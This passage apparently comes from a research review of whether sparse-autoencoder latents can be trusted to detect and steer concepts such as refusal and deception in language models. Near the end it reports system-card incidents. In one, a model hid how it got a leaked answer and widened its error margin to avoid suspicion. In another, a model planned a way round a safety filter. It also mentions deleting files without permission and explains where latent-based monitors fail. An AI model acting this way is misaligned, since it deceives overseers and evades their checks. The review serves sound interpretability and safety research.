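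Once researchers have a description of the concept, people or a language model can label the headlines for it directly, without the latent. If the latent missed half the cases, researchers can see this from the new labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues add that detection and steering lack this safeguard, so an unreliable latent does direct harm in those uses.

The defence is convincing for generating hypotheses, where an arbitrary choice between two near-copies matters little because both would probably lead to the same description. Researchers should still test each hypothesis on new headlines. They could miss a general concept if the dictionary has split it into several narrow latents that each predict clicks only weakly.

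This argument is less convincing for discoveries about the model itself. Peng, Movva and colleagues also cite a study in which latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" became active before a model wrote the second line of a couplet, which suggested that it was planning the rhyme. New labels for the text can't confirm this, because the claim is about what happens inside the model. That study confirmed it with interventions.

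Peng, Movva and colleagues defend SAEs but accept that simpler methods may do better on tasks where researchers specify the concept in advance, such as searching for a deception or refusal latent. They don't rule out better SAE results on these tasks, and they mention some recent ones. But they argue for trusting a discovery because it can be checked without the latent, and that argument doesn't cover a monitor that still depends on the latent to flag transcripts.

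## Does changing the latent change the model's behaviour?

A latent can detect a concept perfectly even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose two models compute identical activations at some layer, but only one has later layers that respond to the latent's direction. The same labelled texts produce the same activations in both models, so regressions on those activations select the latent equally often for both, although only one model uses it.

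A small change $\Delta x$ in the model's activation vector changes an output, such as the score of a possible next word, by roughly $g\cdot\Delta x$, where $g$ measures how sensitive the output is to each entry of that vector. Removing latent $i$, which has activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, therefore changes the output by about $-z_i\,(g\cdot d_i)$. The table used for selection contains $z_i$ but no information about $g$, so no theorem about that table can settle whether the model uses the latent.

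Using the model's own behaviour as the label only partly solves this. A latent might predict refusals without causing them, because it is active on the same texts as whatever does. Resampling the texts preserves this overlap. An intervention can separate the latent from the cause because it changes only that latent's contribution to the activation.

### Removing a latent and adding its direction

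Researchers mostly use two interventions. Ablation removes the latent's contribution, and steering adds its direction with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x - z_i d_i \quad\text{(ablation)}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha\, d_i \quad\text{(steering)}$$

Ablation tests whether the model's behaviour on the chosen texts depends on the latent's contribution. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation because it has no strength to tune. Ablation has no effect on texts where the latent is inactive.

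Steering tests whether adding $\alpha d_i$, a multiple of the latent's decoder direction, to the model's activations is enough to produce the behaviour. Steering doesn't use the encoder, so it can work even if the latent is never active when the behaviour occurs naturally. For small $\alpha$, the effect is about $\alpha\,(g\cdot d_i)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the behaviour measure with respect to the activations. Any other direction $d$ with the same value of $g\cdot d$ would work about equally well, so successful steering doesn't distinguish the latent from those directions.

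### When either of two latents is enough

Redundancy makes both tests harder to interpret. The table shows what happens with two latents, A and B, when either one alone is enough to produce a behaviour and when the behaviour needs both.

| Intervention | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A when both are active | No change | Behaviour disappears |
| Remove A and B | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour disappears |
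| Add A when neither is active | Behaviour appears | No change |
| Add A and B | Behaviour appears | Behaviour appears |

If either of two latents is enough to produce a behaviour, a researcher who removes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies latents for an assistant's personas, reports that removing a single latent rarely changed behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to. They used steering instead, and counted an effect only if it appeared both with and without random sampling of the model's words.

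In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested the effect of removing latents on a simple task. GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". On average, it scored the right name 3.7 points above the wrong one. In an SAE with 1,024 latents, each of the 16 names had a latent that was much more active when that name was the answer. The ten most selective latents perfectly distinguished the test prompts where their name was the answer from those where it wasn't (AUC of 1.00). But removing one of these latents lowered the score gap by an average of only 0.67 points on prompts where its name was the answer.

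Removing 15 such latents at once still left the model correct on 98% of prompts, which Munigety attributes to redundant pathways. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it looks, because the top ten latents belong to ten different names, so each prompt loses at most about one latent for its answer. If the gap falls by 0.67 for ten of the 16 names, the average gap should fall by about 0.42, and it fell by 0.39. The model can evidently do without a name's most selective latent, but the experiment didn't remove several latents for the same name.

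*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) removes sets of latents that are active when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. On one task, removing nine of these latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Accuracy averaged 93.6% across 20 control tests, each of which removed nine other latents with similar activation frequency and strength. Removing the task-active latents lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points.

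This is good evidence that the sets matter, but the paper notes that it doesn't show each latent to be necessary. A researcher could test that by removing the whole set and then restoring the latents one at a time. If several latents each bring the behaviour back on their own, they are substitutes. Testing every combination takes 512 runs for nine latents, but about $10^{15}$ for 50.

### Latents that are never active

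An ablation can also have no effect because the latent was already inactive. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked for such cases in a small artificial model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on the model's activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the closest decoder direction. Bal then gave the model inputs that each contained only one feature and checked whether the matching latent was active.

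In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active. The abstract describes these as 77% of the features that passed a cosine similarity threshold of 0.90, but only one of the 17 passed it. A later, more tightly controlled run is a fairer test. Among matches that passed the threshold, 3 of 18 were inactive in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in a good one.

All five had the same cause. The model stores some features in pairs that point in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned one latent for the line. That latent is active for only one feature of the pair, because activations can't be negative. Bal's comparison ignored the sign of the cosine similarity, so it matched the latent to both features. Keeping the sign would have excluded all five.

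In these cases, removing the latent had no effect on the feature for which it was inactive, but pushing the activation opposite to the latent's direction raised that feature's output 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the average other output. A latent's direction can therefore control a feature even when the latent is useless for monitoring it.

Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, using eight prompts with each concept and eight without it. Only seven concepts had a latent that passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven latents was never active on its concept's prompts. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of inactive matches runs from about 0.4% to 58%, so the test is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Researchers can easily check for it before they intervene by counting how often the latent is active on texts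 with the concept.

### Latents that respond and latents that produce

A latent may also be active when a concept appears in the text but have little influence on what the model writes next. Arad and colleagues measured a latent's response to the input and its effect on the output separately. For each latent, they passed its decoder direction straight to the model's final layer and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list.

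For the output score, they strongly amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the listed tokens became:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, $r$ is its rank among all possible next tokens, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary.

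One study scored 100 random latents in every layer of two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and latents in between scored low on both. One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary". Steering with it did nothing useful at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promoted the word "hair" had an input score of zero, but steering with it made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

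Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement in steering, but this compares their filtered latents with published scores from an earlier benchmark. When they reran the benchmark without the filter, they got higher scores than the published ones, averaging 0.29 in one layer and 0.39 in another on a scale from 0 to 2. The filter raised these averages to 0.55 and 0.47. It also drops any concept whose latent scores poorly, so it may raise the average partly by leaving out hard concepts, which doesn't help a researcher who needs to control one particular concept.

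The output score also favours latents that promote specific words. A latent that made a model more deceptive could affect many answers without promoting any particular set of 20 tokens, so its output score might be low.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, asked whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a language model's description of a latent predicted when that latent would be active. Their steering score combined how well the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text.

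The rank correlation between how interpretable an SAE was and how well it steered was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs therefore also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs.

The team then kept only the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33, compared with 0.23 for latents selected by output score. The rank correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Their method tried several subsets of latents and kept the best one for each SAE, so its advantage may be somewhat inflated. The correlations also compare whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether a clearly described latent steers better than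 others in the same dictionary.

Munigety's results suggest that the most selective latents may even affect the model's behaviour less. Among the ten name latents, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects when removed (correlation −0.56). But if selectivity and effect were unrelated, a sample of ten latents would still show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 9% of the time.

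### Top-ranked sets against partly random ones

If many directions can produce a behaviour, the exact ranking of latents shouldn't matter much for steering. Liu and colleagues tested this on three tasks: relying on the prompt instead of memorised facts, writing positively, and avoiding toxic text. As they increased the number of latents from 100 to 1,500, success generally rose quickly, then levelled off or fell.

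Some of the partly random sets steered better than the true top 100, but a typical set shares about 75 latents with the top 100. This is because about half of the 50 randomly drawn latents in each set come from ranks 51 to 100.

Chance could also explain why some of the 32 random sets did better than the top 100. If all 33 sets were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, at least one random set would beat the top 100 about 97% of the time. So the experiment is evidence that many sets are roughly interchangeable, but not that any particular set is better than the top 100.

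Liu and colleagues provide firmer evidence by filling part of each set with latents whose decoder directions were close to those of top-ranked latents. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, this raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection rule, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. They think this recovers parts of concepts that the SAE had split between latents. If so, a latent's rank is a poor guide to whether it contributes to the behaviour.

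### How hard to push, and compared with what

Steering with enough strength will usually change a model's output somehow, so researchers have to show that the effect is specific. Suppose a behaviour depends on one direction, and a latent has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it. To move the activation 3 units along that direction, a researcher has to add 10 units of the latent's direction. This also moves the activation about 9.5 units in directions unrelated to the behaviour.

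The steering strength a latent needs also varies for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that it partly depends on how closely other decoder directions surround the latent's own. The rank correlations reached 0.55 in absolute value on Gemma-2 but only 0.27 on Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing latents at one fixed strength could therefore favour those that are easy to steer with over those that are more relevant to the concept.

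Side effects can even raise a method's success rate. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on toxic text, one method scored unusually well on Llama-2-7B because the model no longer wrote anything meaningful. The success rate counted any non-toxic text as a success, even if it was meaningless.

A common control is to add a random vector of the same length as the one used for the latent. In an activation with 4,096 entries, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/64 in magnitude, so the random vector should do very little if only the latent's direction matters. If it works nearly as well as the latent, the latent's effect probably comes from disturbing the model in general.

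Lee, Lee and colleagues used this control in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) to test whether changing a latent can stop a model from leaking personal details. They trained three models on invented medical notes that contained names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. For each type of detail, at three layers per model, they picked the latent that most reduced the probability of the correct detail. They then subtracted twice that latent's contribution and tested the effect on new examples.

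In 17 of the 36 cases, the log-probability of the correct detail fell by at least 0.3, which would look like success under the usual measure. Only one case also met the stricter conditions, which required the correct detail to drop in rank and both effects to be at least five times as large as with random directions. Lowering that factor to two raised the count to only three.

The case that passed, a latent for names in Llama, shows that a single latent can have a specific effect. Lee and colleagues tried 20 random decoder directions from the same dictionary, at the same strength and on the same tokens, and none had a comparable effect. Changing the names latent changed accuracy on three question-answering tests by at most one point, while accuracy dropped by 12 to 34 points in two of the cases that failed.

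Random decoder directions can be a tougher control than fully random ones, because the model's activations use them. In one Llama case, the chosen latent had a much larger effect than fully random directions, but 14 of the 20 random decoder directions did better. For names in a middle layer of Gemma, all 20 did better than the chosen latent. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses another control, which shuffles the examples between the two classes and then computes the difference in mean activation. This gives a direction drawn from the same activations but with no consistent relation to the concept.

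Lee and colleagues also ran an ablation test, but it is less informative. They compared texts containing the real detail with texts containing a substitute, then measured how much of the difference in log-probability remained after they removed one latent just before the detail. For 146 of 150 latents, the remaining difference was between half and twice what remained after a random intervention, so they called these latents indistinguishable from random. But both interventions usually left nearly all of the difference. If the random intervention had no effect, a latent responsible for 40% of the difference would still count as indistinguishable. They also removed only one latent at a time, so redundancy could hide a latent's role.

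Even an intervention with a specific effect doesn't show that SAE training found one of the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues tested targeted edits using their partly random SAEs, whose directions had to stay fairly close to their random starting points. These SAEs were as useful for editing as fully trained ones, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72.

### Other prompts and other dictionaries

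An intervention's effect can also depend on the prompt's wording. Munigety reworded the sentences so that they ended, for example, "it was Tom who handed a drink to". The name latents were nearly as active as before and still detected their names perfectly, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the latent that detected "Sid", it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. Researchers who want to use a latent for control therefore need to repeat the intervention when the wording changes, rather than rely on the latent's detection scores.

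The effect may also be specific to one trained dictionary. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* describes a way to test this on a vision model. The method is to remove a latent, then remove its closest match from a dictionary trained with another seed, and compare how the model's output changes. The second dictionary may have split the latent, so the method also includes removing several of that dictionary's latents together. If neither removal reproduces the original effect, the second dictionary has no direct replacement for the latent, even if it contains a latent with a similar decoder direction.

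## What has happened when latents were chosen for refusal and deception?

It is usually easy to tell from a model's answer whether it refused a request, but much harder to tell whether it deceived someone, since a false answer may just be a mistake. Researchers have tested refusal latents more thoroughly than deception latents, and mostly in sets rather than individually.

### Twenty latents at a time

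In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for a small set of latents that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. They worked with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, kept 20 latents each time, and compared four selection rules:

- *Similarity.* Choose the latents whose decoder directions are closest to a refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests.
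- *Activation difference.* Choose the latents whose activations differ most between the two kinds of request.
- *Estimated effect.* Choose the latents with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the answer, which in a refusal is often "I".
- *Combination.* Shortlist the ten most similar latents in each layer, then keep those with the largest estimated effect.

The team weakened the chosen latents and counted how often the model then complied with harmful requests. Combining similarity and estimated effect produced effective sets in both models. Similarity alone worked on Llama but not on Gemma, and estimated effect alone did poorly. The team chose the latents separately for each request and tested them on that same request, so the results show that a small set can control refusal, but not that a set chosen in advance would work on new requests.

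Yeo and colleagues also chose a set of 20 latents for each of seven categories of harm. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven sets. Changing these shared latents affected refusals much more than changing the category-specific ones, even within the specific latents' own category. The specific latents seem to represent the harmful content and to act partly through the shared ones. Weakening the specific latents cut the shared latents' activation by about half in both models, while weakening much larger random sets cut it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

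The activation of the shared latents also tracks whether the model refuses. When a reworded harmful request got past the model's safety training, their activation was 73% lower in Gemma and 40% lower in Llama than on a plainly worded version that the model refused. When the rewording failed, activation was only 18% and 10% lower. But the researchers changed the shared latents as a group, so we don't know whether changing any one of them alone would have been enough.

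One of their results seems to contradict the finding that dense probes usually detect concepts better than latents do, but much of the difference comes from how the classifiers were scored. They trained classifiers to separate plainly harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested them on disguised harmful requests that the model had complied with. The paper treats "harmless" as the correct label for these requests, because the model didn't refuse them. On Llama, a classifier using only the shared latents scored 66%, and a dense probe scored 3% because it labelled 97% of the requests harmful, as a safety monitor should. The shared latents are better than the dense probe at predicting whether the model will refuse a request, but worse at detecting whether the request is harmful.

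### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether different kinds of refusal use the same latents. It uses 11 categories of refusal from existing datasets. Some involve harm, such as hate speech or help with crimes. In others, the request is incomplete, asks for something the model can't do, or treats the model as human.

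For each category, they ranked latents by how much more often each was active on requests the model refused than on harmless requests it answered, looking only at the token just before the answer. They tried sets of 1 to 15 latents, and steering worked best with about ten and was unstable with fewer. This is fairly direct evidence that the top latent alone does not reliably control refusal, at least when latents are chosen this way.

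Adding the average direction of the ten latents made Gemma-2-9B refuse more, and random sets of ten had much weaker effects. At the highest strength, the model refused 71% to 100% of the requests it should have refused, depending on the category that supplied the latents, but it also refused 65% to 100% of harmless requests. So the latents influence how readily the model refuses but contribute little to distinguishing the requests it should refuse from harmless ones.

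The team also computed a dense direction for each category from the difference in mean activation. These directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Steering with any of them raised refusals to broadly similar levels, but the kind of refusal differed. When the team steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as human, all its refusals cited its own limits, such as having no body. With the direction for inappropriate topics, all its refusals cited safety or ethics. The pattern was less clear in Llama, and each result rests on 25 prompts. Still, the results suggest that many directions can make a model refuse, but that the choice of direction affects the reason the model gives.

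The dense directions hardly depended on which prompts the team used. Directions from random samples of 32 refused and 32 answered requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the direction from a pool of about 20,000. A ranking of latents with similar scores can change much more with the choice of prompts.

To measure how much the categories have in common, Joad and colleagues listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each of the 11 categories. In each of three layers, about 880 latents were on all 11 lists, and only about 1,200 were on at least one. They interpret this as a large shared core with a tail of specialised latents. But the lists may exaggerate the overlap. Few latents are active on any given token, so fewer than 1,000 may have a positive difference. Latents with a difference of exactly zero would then fill the rest of each list, and many of the same ones could appear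 on every list because sorting software often puts tied entries in the same order.

GPT-4's descriptions of these latents also changed with the data. It described each latent after seeing the 20 requests on which the latent was most active. With all the datasets combined, it described latent 7137 as responding to requests with missing input or external content. When the requests were all about crime, it described the same latent as "Malware and doxxing requests", and when they were all requests the model couldn't fulfil, it described the latent as responding to requests to translate or transcribe attached media. A latent that is active on many kinds of refused request will look like a malware latent if every request in the sample is about crime.

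### A latent for the first word

The strongest case for a single latent comes from a different kind of refusal, in which a model responds that it doesn't know something. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 factual questions. It refused 147 and answered 402 wrongly. Nearly all the refusals began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

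Kazei trained a probe to tell upcoming refusals from wrong answers, then ranked the 32,768 latents in a public dictionary in three ways: by how strongly the encoder responded to the probe's direction, by how close each latent's decoder direction was to it, and by how much each latent's activation differed between refusals and wrong answers. Latent 2191 was the only one in the top eight of all three rankings.

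Kazei then took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added the latent's direction to the activation once, just before the answer. At sufficient strength, this raised the number of questions for which a typical refusal opening was the most likely first token from 0 to 30. Kazei had chosen the latent before running any interventions, and random directions of the same length had no comparable effect at moderate strengths.

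Only about a third of these answers became full refusals. The others began with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. When Kazei made the model start with "As" without changing its activations, it also completed a refusal about a third of the time. The latent therefore seems to produce refusals by making the model start with "As", so "about to write 'As'" would be a more accurate name for it than "refusal".

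Latent 2191 works less well as a detector. It was active before every refusal but also before 49% of the wrong answers, so fewer than half of the answers it preceded in these two groups were refusals. At least three other latents separated refusals from wrong answers better, so a researcher who ranked latents only by that difference would have chosen one of them. A latent for apologies was active before 97% of refusals, but steering the model just as strongly along its direction never made it apologise.

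One latent can be enough to start a refusal, but other directions worked too. The probe's direction, 81 degrees from the latent's, had the same effect on the first word at about twice the strength. A direction that Kazei optimised to produce the opening words needed less strength than the latent.

All 147 refusals in the study concerned events after the model's training data ended, and Kazei did not test whether the same direction matters when a model refuses a harmful request. The dictionary came from the version of the model before instruction training and explained only half of the variance in the activations Kazei studied.

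### Two effective lists with little in common

If many directions can produce refusals, two good selection methods might choose almost entirely different units. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found this for neurons, rather than SAE latents, in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. Each neuron in their study is one row of a weight matrix and computes one of a layer's outputs. They ranked these rows with several methods, switched off the highest-ranked ones, and measured whether the model refused harmful requests more often.

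Two of the methods estimate how much each row contributes to the model's output. One traces the output backwards through the network layer by layer, and the other adds up the output's sensitivity as the input changes gradually from a baseline to its real value. In four models and for five kinds of harm, the two methods' lists of the top 1% of rows had a Jaccard index of only 3 to 6%, so each list shared about 6 to 11% of its rows with the other. Two random lists would share about 1%.

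On Llama-3.1-8B, both methods raised refusals of hateful requests from 49% to more than 80%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. But on a harder set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

The choice of rows still mattered, because although many lists evidently work, most don't. When the team switched off the same number of random rows in each layer, the model refused 27% of hateful requests, compared with 81% when the team switched off the selected rows in the same test.

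Eswar and colleagues also show that a stable ranking can be wrong. Ranking rows by their average activation gave almost the same order with 8 texts as with 128 (a rank correlation of 0.994). But when the team removed the 30% of rows that this method ranked least important for ordinary text, the model predicted text badly. The two contribution-based methods gave less stable rankings, but removing the rows they ranked lowest did far less damage. When the team used average activation to select rows for refusal, refusals of hateful requests fell to 12%.

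The overlap figure can't be applied directly to latents. The top 1% in Llama-3.1-8B contains roughly 14,000 rows, and an SAE may concentrate refusal in far fewer units. Ranking by average activation also differs from ranking latents by mean difference, which at least compares two classes. For latents too, though, a successful intervention on one selection doesn't show whether a different selection would have done as well.

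### Latents with "deception" in the label

The best-known test of deception latents chose them by their automatic labels rather than by a selection rule. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a board game with secret factions for *The Secret Agenda*. They gave each model the transcript of a game in which it was the hidden leader of one faction and the other players were demanding to know its allegiance. Lying was the easiest way to win. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only two games.

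The team then searched a public dictionary of a Gemma model's latents for relevant labels. They found latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in the news, but all four were inactive during most of the lies. A latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active, but the game is about secret roles, so it might have been just as active if the model had told the truth.

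This is less surprising given that labels are based on the texts that activate a latent most, and for deception those texts are likely to be about betrayal or fraud. A model that falsely claims to belong to the other faction can do so in an ordinary sentence that mentions neither betrayal nor fraud. Searching the labels therefore finds latents for the topic of deception, which may not be active when the model itself deceives. Anthropic's monitoring had the opposite problem, because latents became active when the model was only reading about a concept.

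DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by adjusting more than 100 latents with labels related to deception. The model kept lying whether they turned the latents down or up. Turning down a latent about bananas with the same tool did stop the model from mentioning them. Redundancy could explain some of the failure. The team calls its findings preliminary. They are good evidence against choosing deception latents by label, but they don't show that the dictionary lacks a latent for lying.

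In a second experiment, the team selected latents from examples instead. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and ranked latents by the difference in mean activation between cases where it made the trade and cases where it refused. The two groups looked clearly separate when the team plotted their activations. But the top latents had labels such as "Securities market regulation", "Trade execution code patterns" and "Quantity fields in structured data", which describe the trade rather than dishonesty. Someone who called one of them the model's insider-trading latent would probably find it active during legal trades too.

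### Lies of one kind and another

Anyone choosing latents from examples of deception must decide which kinds of deception to use. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on data that included 1,000 examples of inventing facts, leaving things out and exaggerating, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. They used Gemma-2-27B and compared dense probes with probes on all 131,072 latents of a public dictionary. The table shows the AUC of their logistic regressions, where guessing would score 0.50. The last column shows the AUC when they trained and tested a probe on the same kind of lie, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

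| What the model lied about | Dense probe | SAE probe | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user of something false | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Knowing the user's gender, which it had learned to keep secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77–0.78 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knew how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.76–0.79 |

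The dictionary made little difference. Moustafa and colleagues didn't run thorough significance tests, so the small gaps between the first two columns mean little. The much larger gaps to the last column suggest that the activations contain information about each kind of lie, but that a probe trained on other kinds doesn't detect it.

In the last row, the scores are so far below 0.50 that the probes tended to rate lies as more honest than truthful answers. A monitor built on such a probe would mostly flag truthful answers. On another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, most scores for this kind of lie were between 0.12 and 0.19. The lie is a false claim not to know something dangerous, which closely resembles a refusal. Moustafa and colleagues suspect that such answers mix deception with the effects of safety training.

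The team also trained dense probes on Mistral using only invention, only omission, only exaggeration, or a mixture of all three. The best training set depended on the type of lie they were testing for, and the mixture was never best.

These probes could use every latent in the dictionary, so the study doesn't test any latent on its own. A single latent might transfer better if it responded only to what all lies have in common. But a researcher can't identify such a latent from one kind of lie, because a latent specific to that kind may score just as well. The researcher would need examples of several kinds, with at least one kind set aside for testing.

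### Named latents in a safety assessment

Besides using named latents to monitor training, Anthropic used them as evidence about particular incidents in its Claude Mythos Preview system card. In one, the team had told an earlier version of the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. An overly broad search accidentally revealed the answer. The model submitted it without saying how it had found it, and widened the margin of error so the result wouldn't look suspicious.

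No worrying latents were active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model found the answer by accident. Latents for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared. Latents for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active while the model chose the margin of error. The model's written reasoning already showed that it was trying to look plausible, so the latents supported a conclusion that readers could reach without them.

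In another incident, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script, and the model planned a way round the filter. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the plan, although the text mentioned none of these things. But when Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in words, the descriptions indicated that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the act of getting round a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong.

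The summary of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the model sometimes takes reckless actions, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. A latent for policy violations could support the claim that the model represents a rule as broken, but showing that the model represents its own action as wrong would take more evidence.

Evidence of this kind also needs a base rate. Many latents are active on each token, and a long transcript has thousands of tokens, so someone reading the labels will probably find a few ominous ones in innocent sessions too. Anthropic made a suitable comparison for another set of directions, which represent emotions and character traits, by measuring their activity just before destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, and at similar points where the model stopped to think instead.

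The card reports that, for the experiments on destructive actions, the team assembled a large panel of latents and other directions that seemed relevant from their interpretations, then steered the model with them. The three groups that reliably changed the model's behaviour were directions for emotions and character traits. Directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more common, contrary to what their names would suggest. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic also used gradients to estimate which latents most influenced the output. *Section 4b* of the same summary says that an automated pipeline found the latents for monitoring.

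Steering with a named latent could also give opposite results at different strengths. Amplifying the "unsafe and risky code" latent made the model refuse to search for credentials. Weakening it also reduced the searching, because the model then did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common and stronger amplification made it rarer. Anthropic suggests that such latents represent both the forbidden act and a negative attitude towards it. A test at a single strength could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about what a latent does.

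Anthropic also found that the effects of individual latents often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It found no clear relation between a latent's effect on behaviour and the change in its activation during that stage. A latent that passes a steering test on one version of a model therefore needs testing again on the next, even if the dictionary and the label stay the same.
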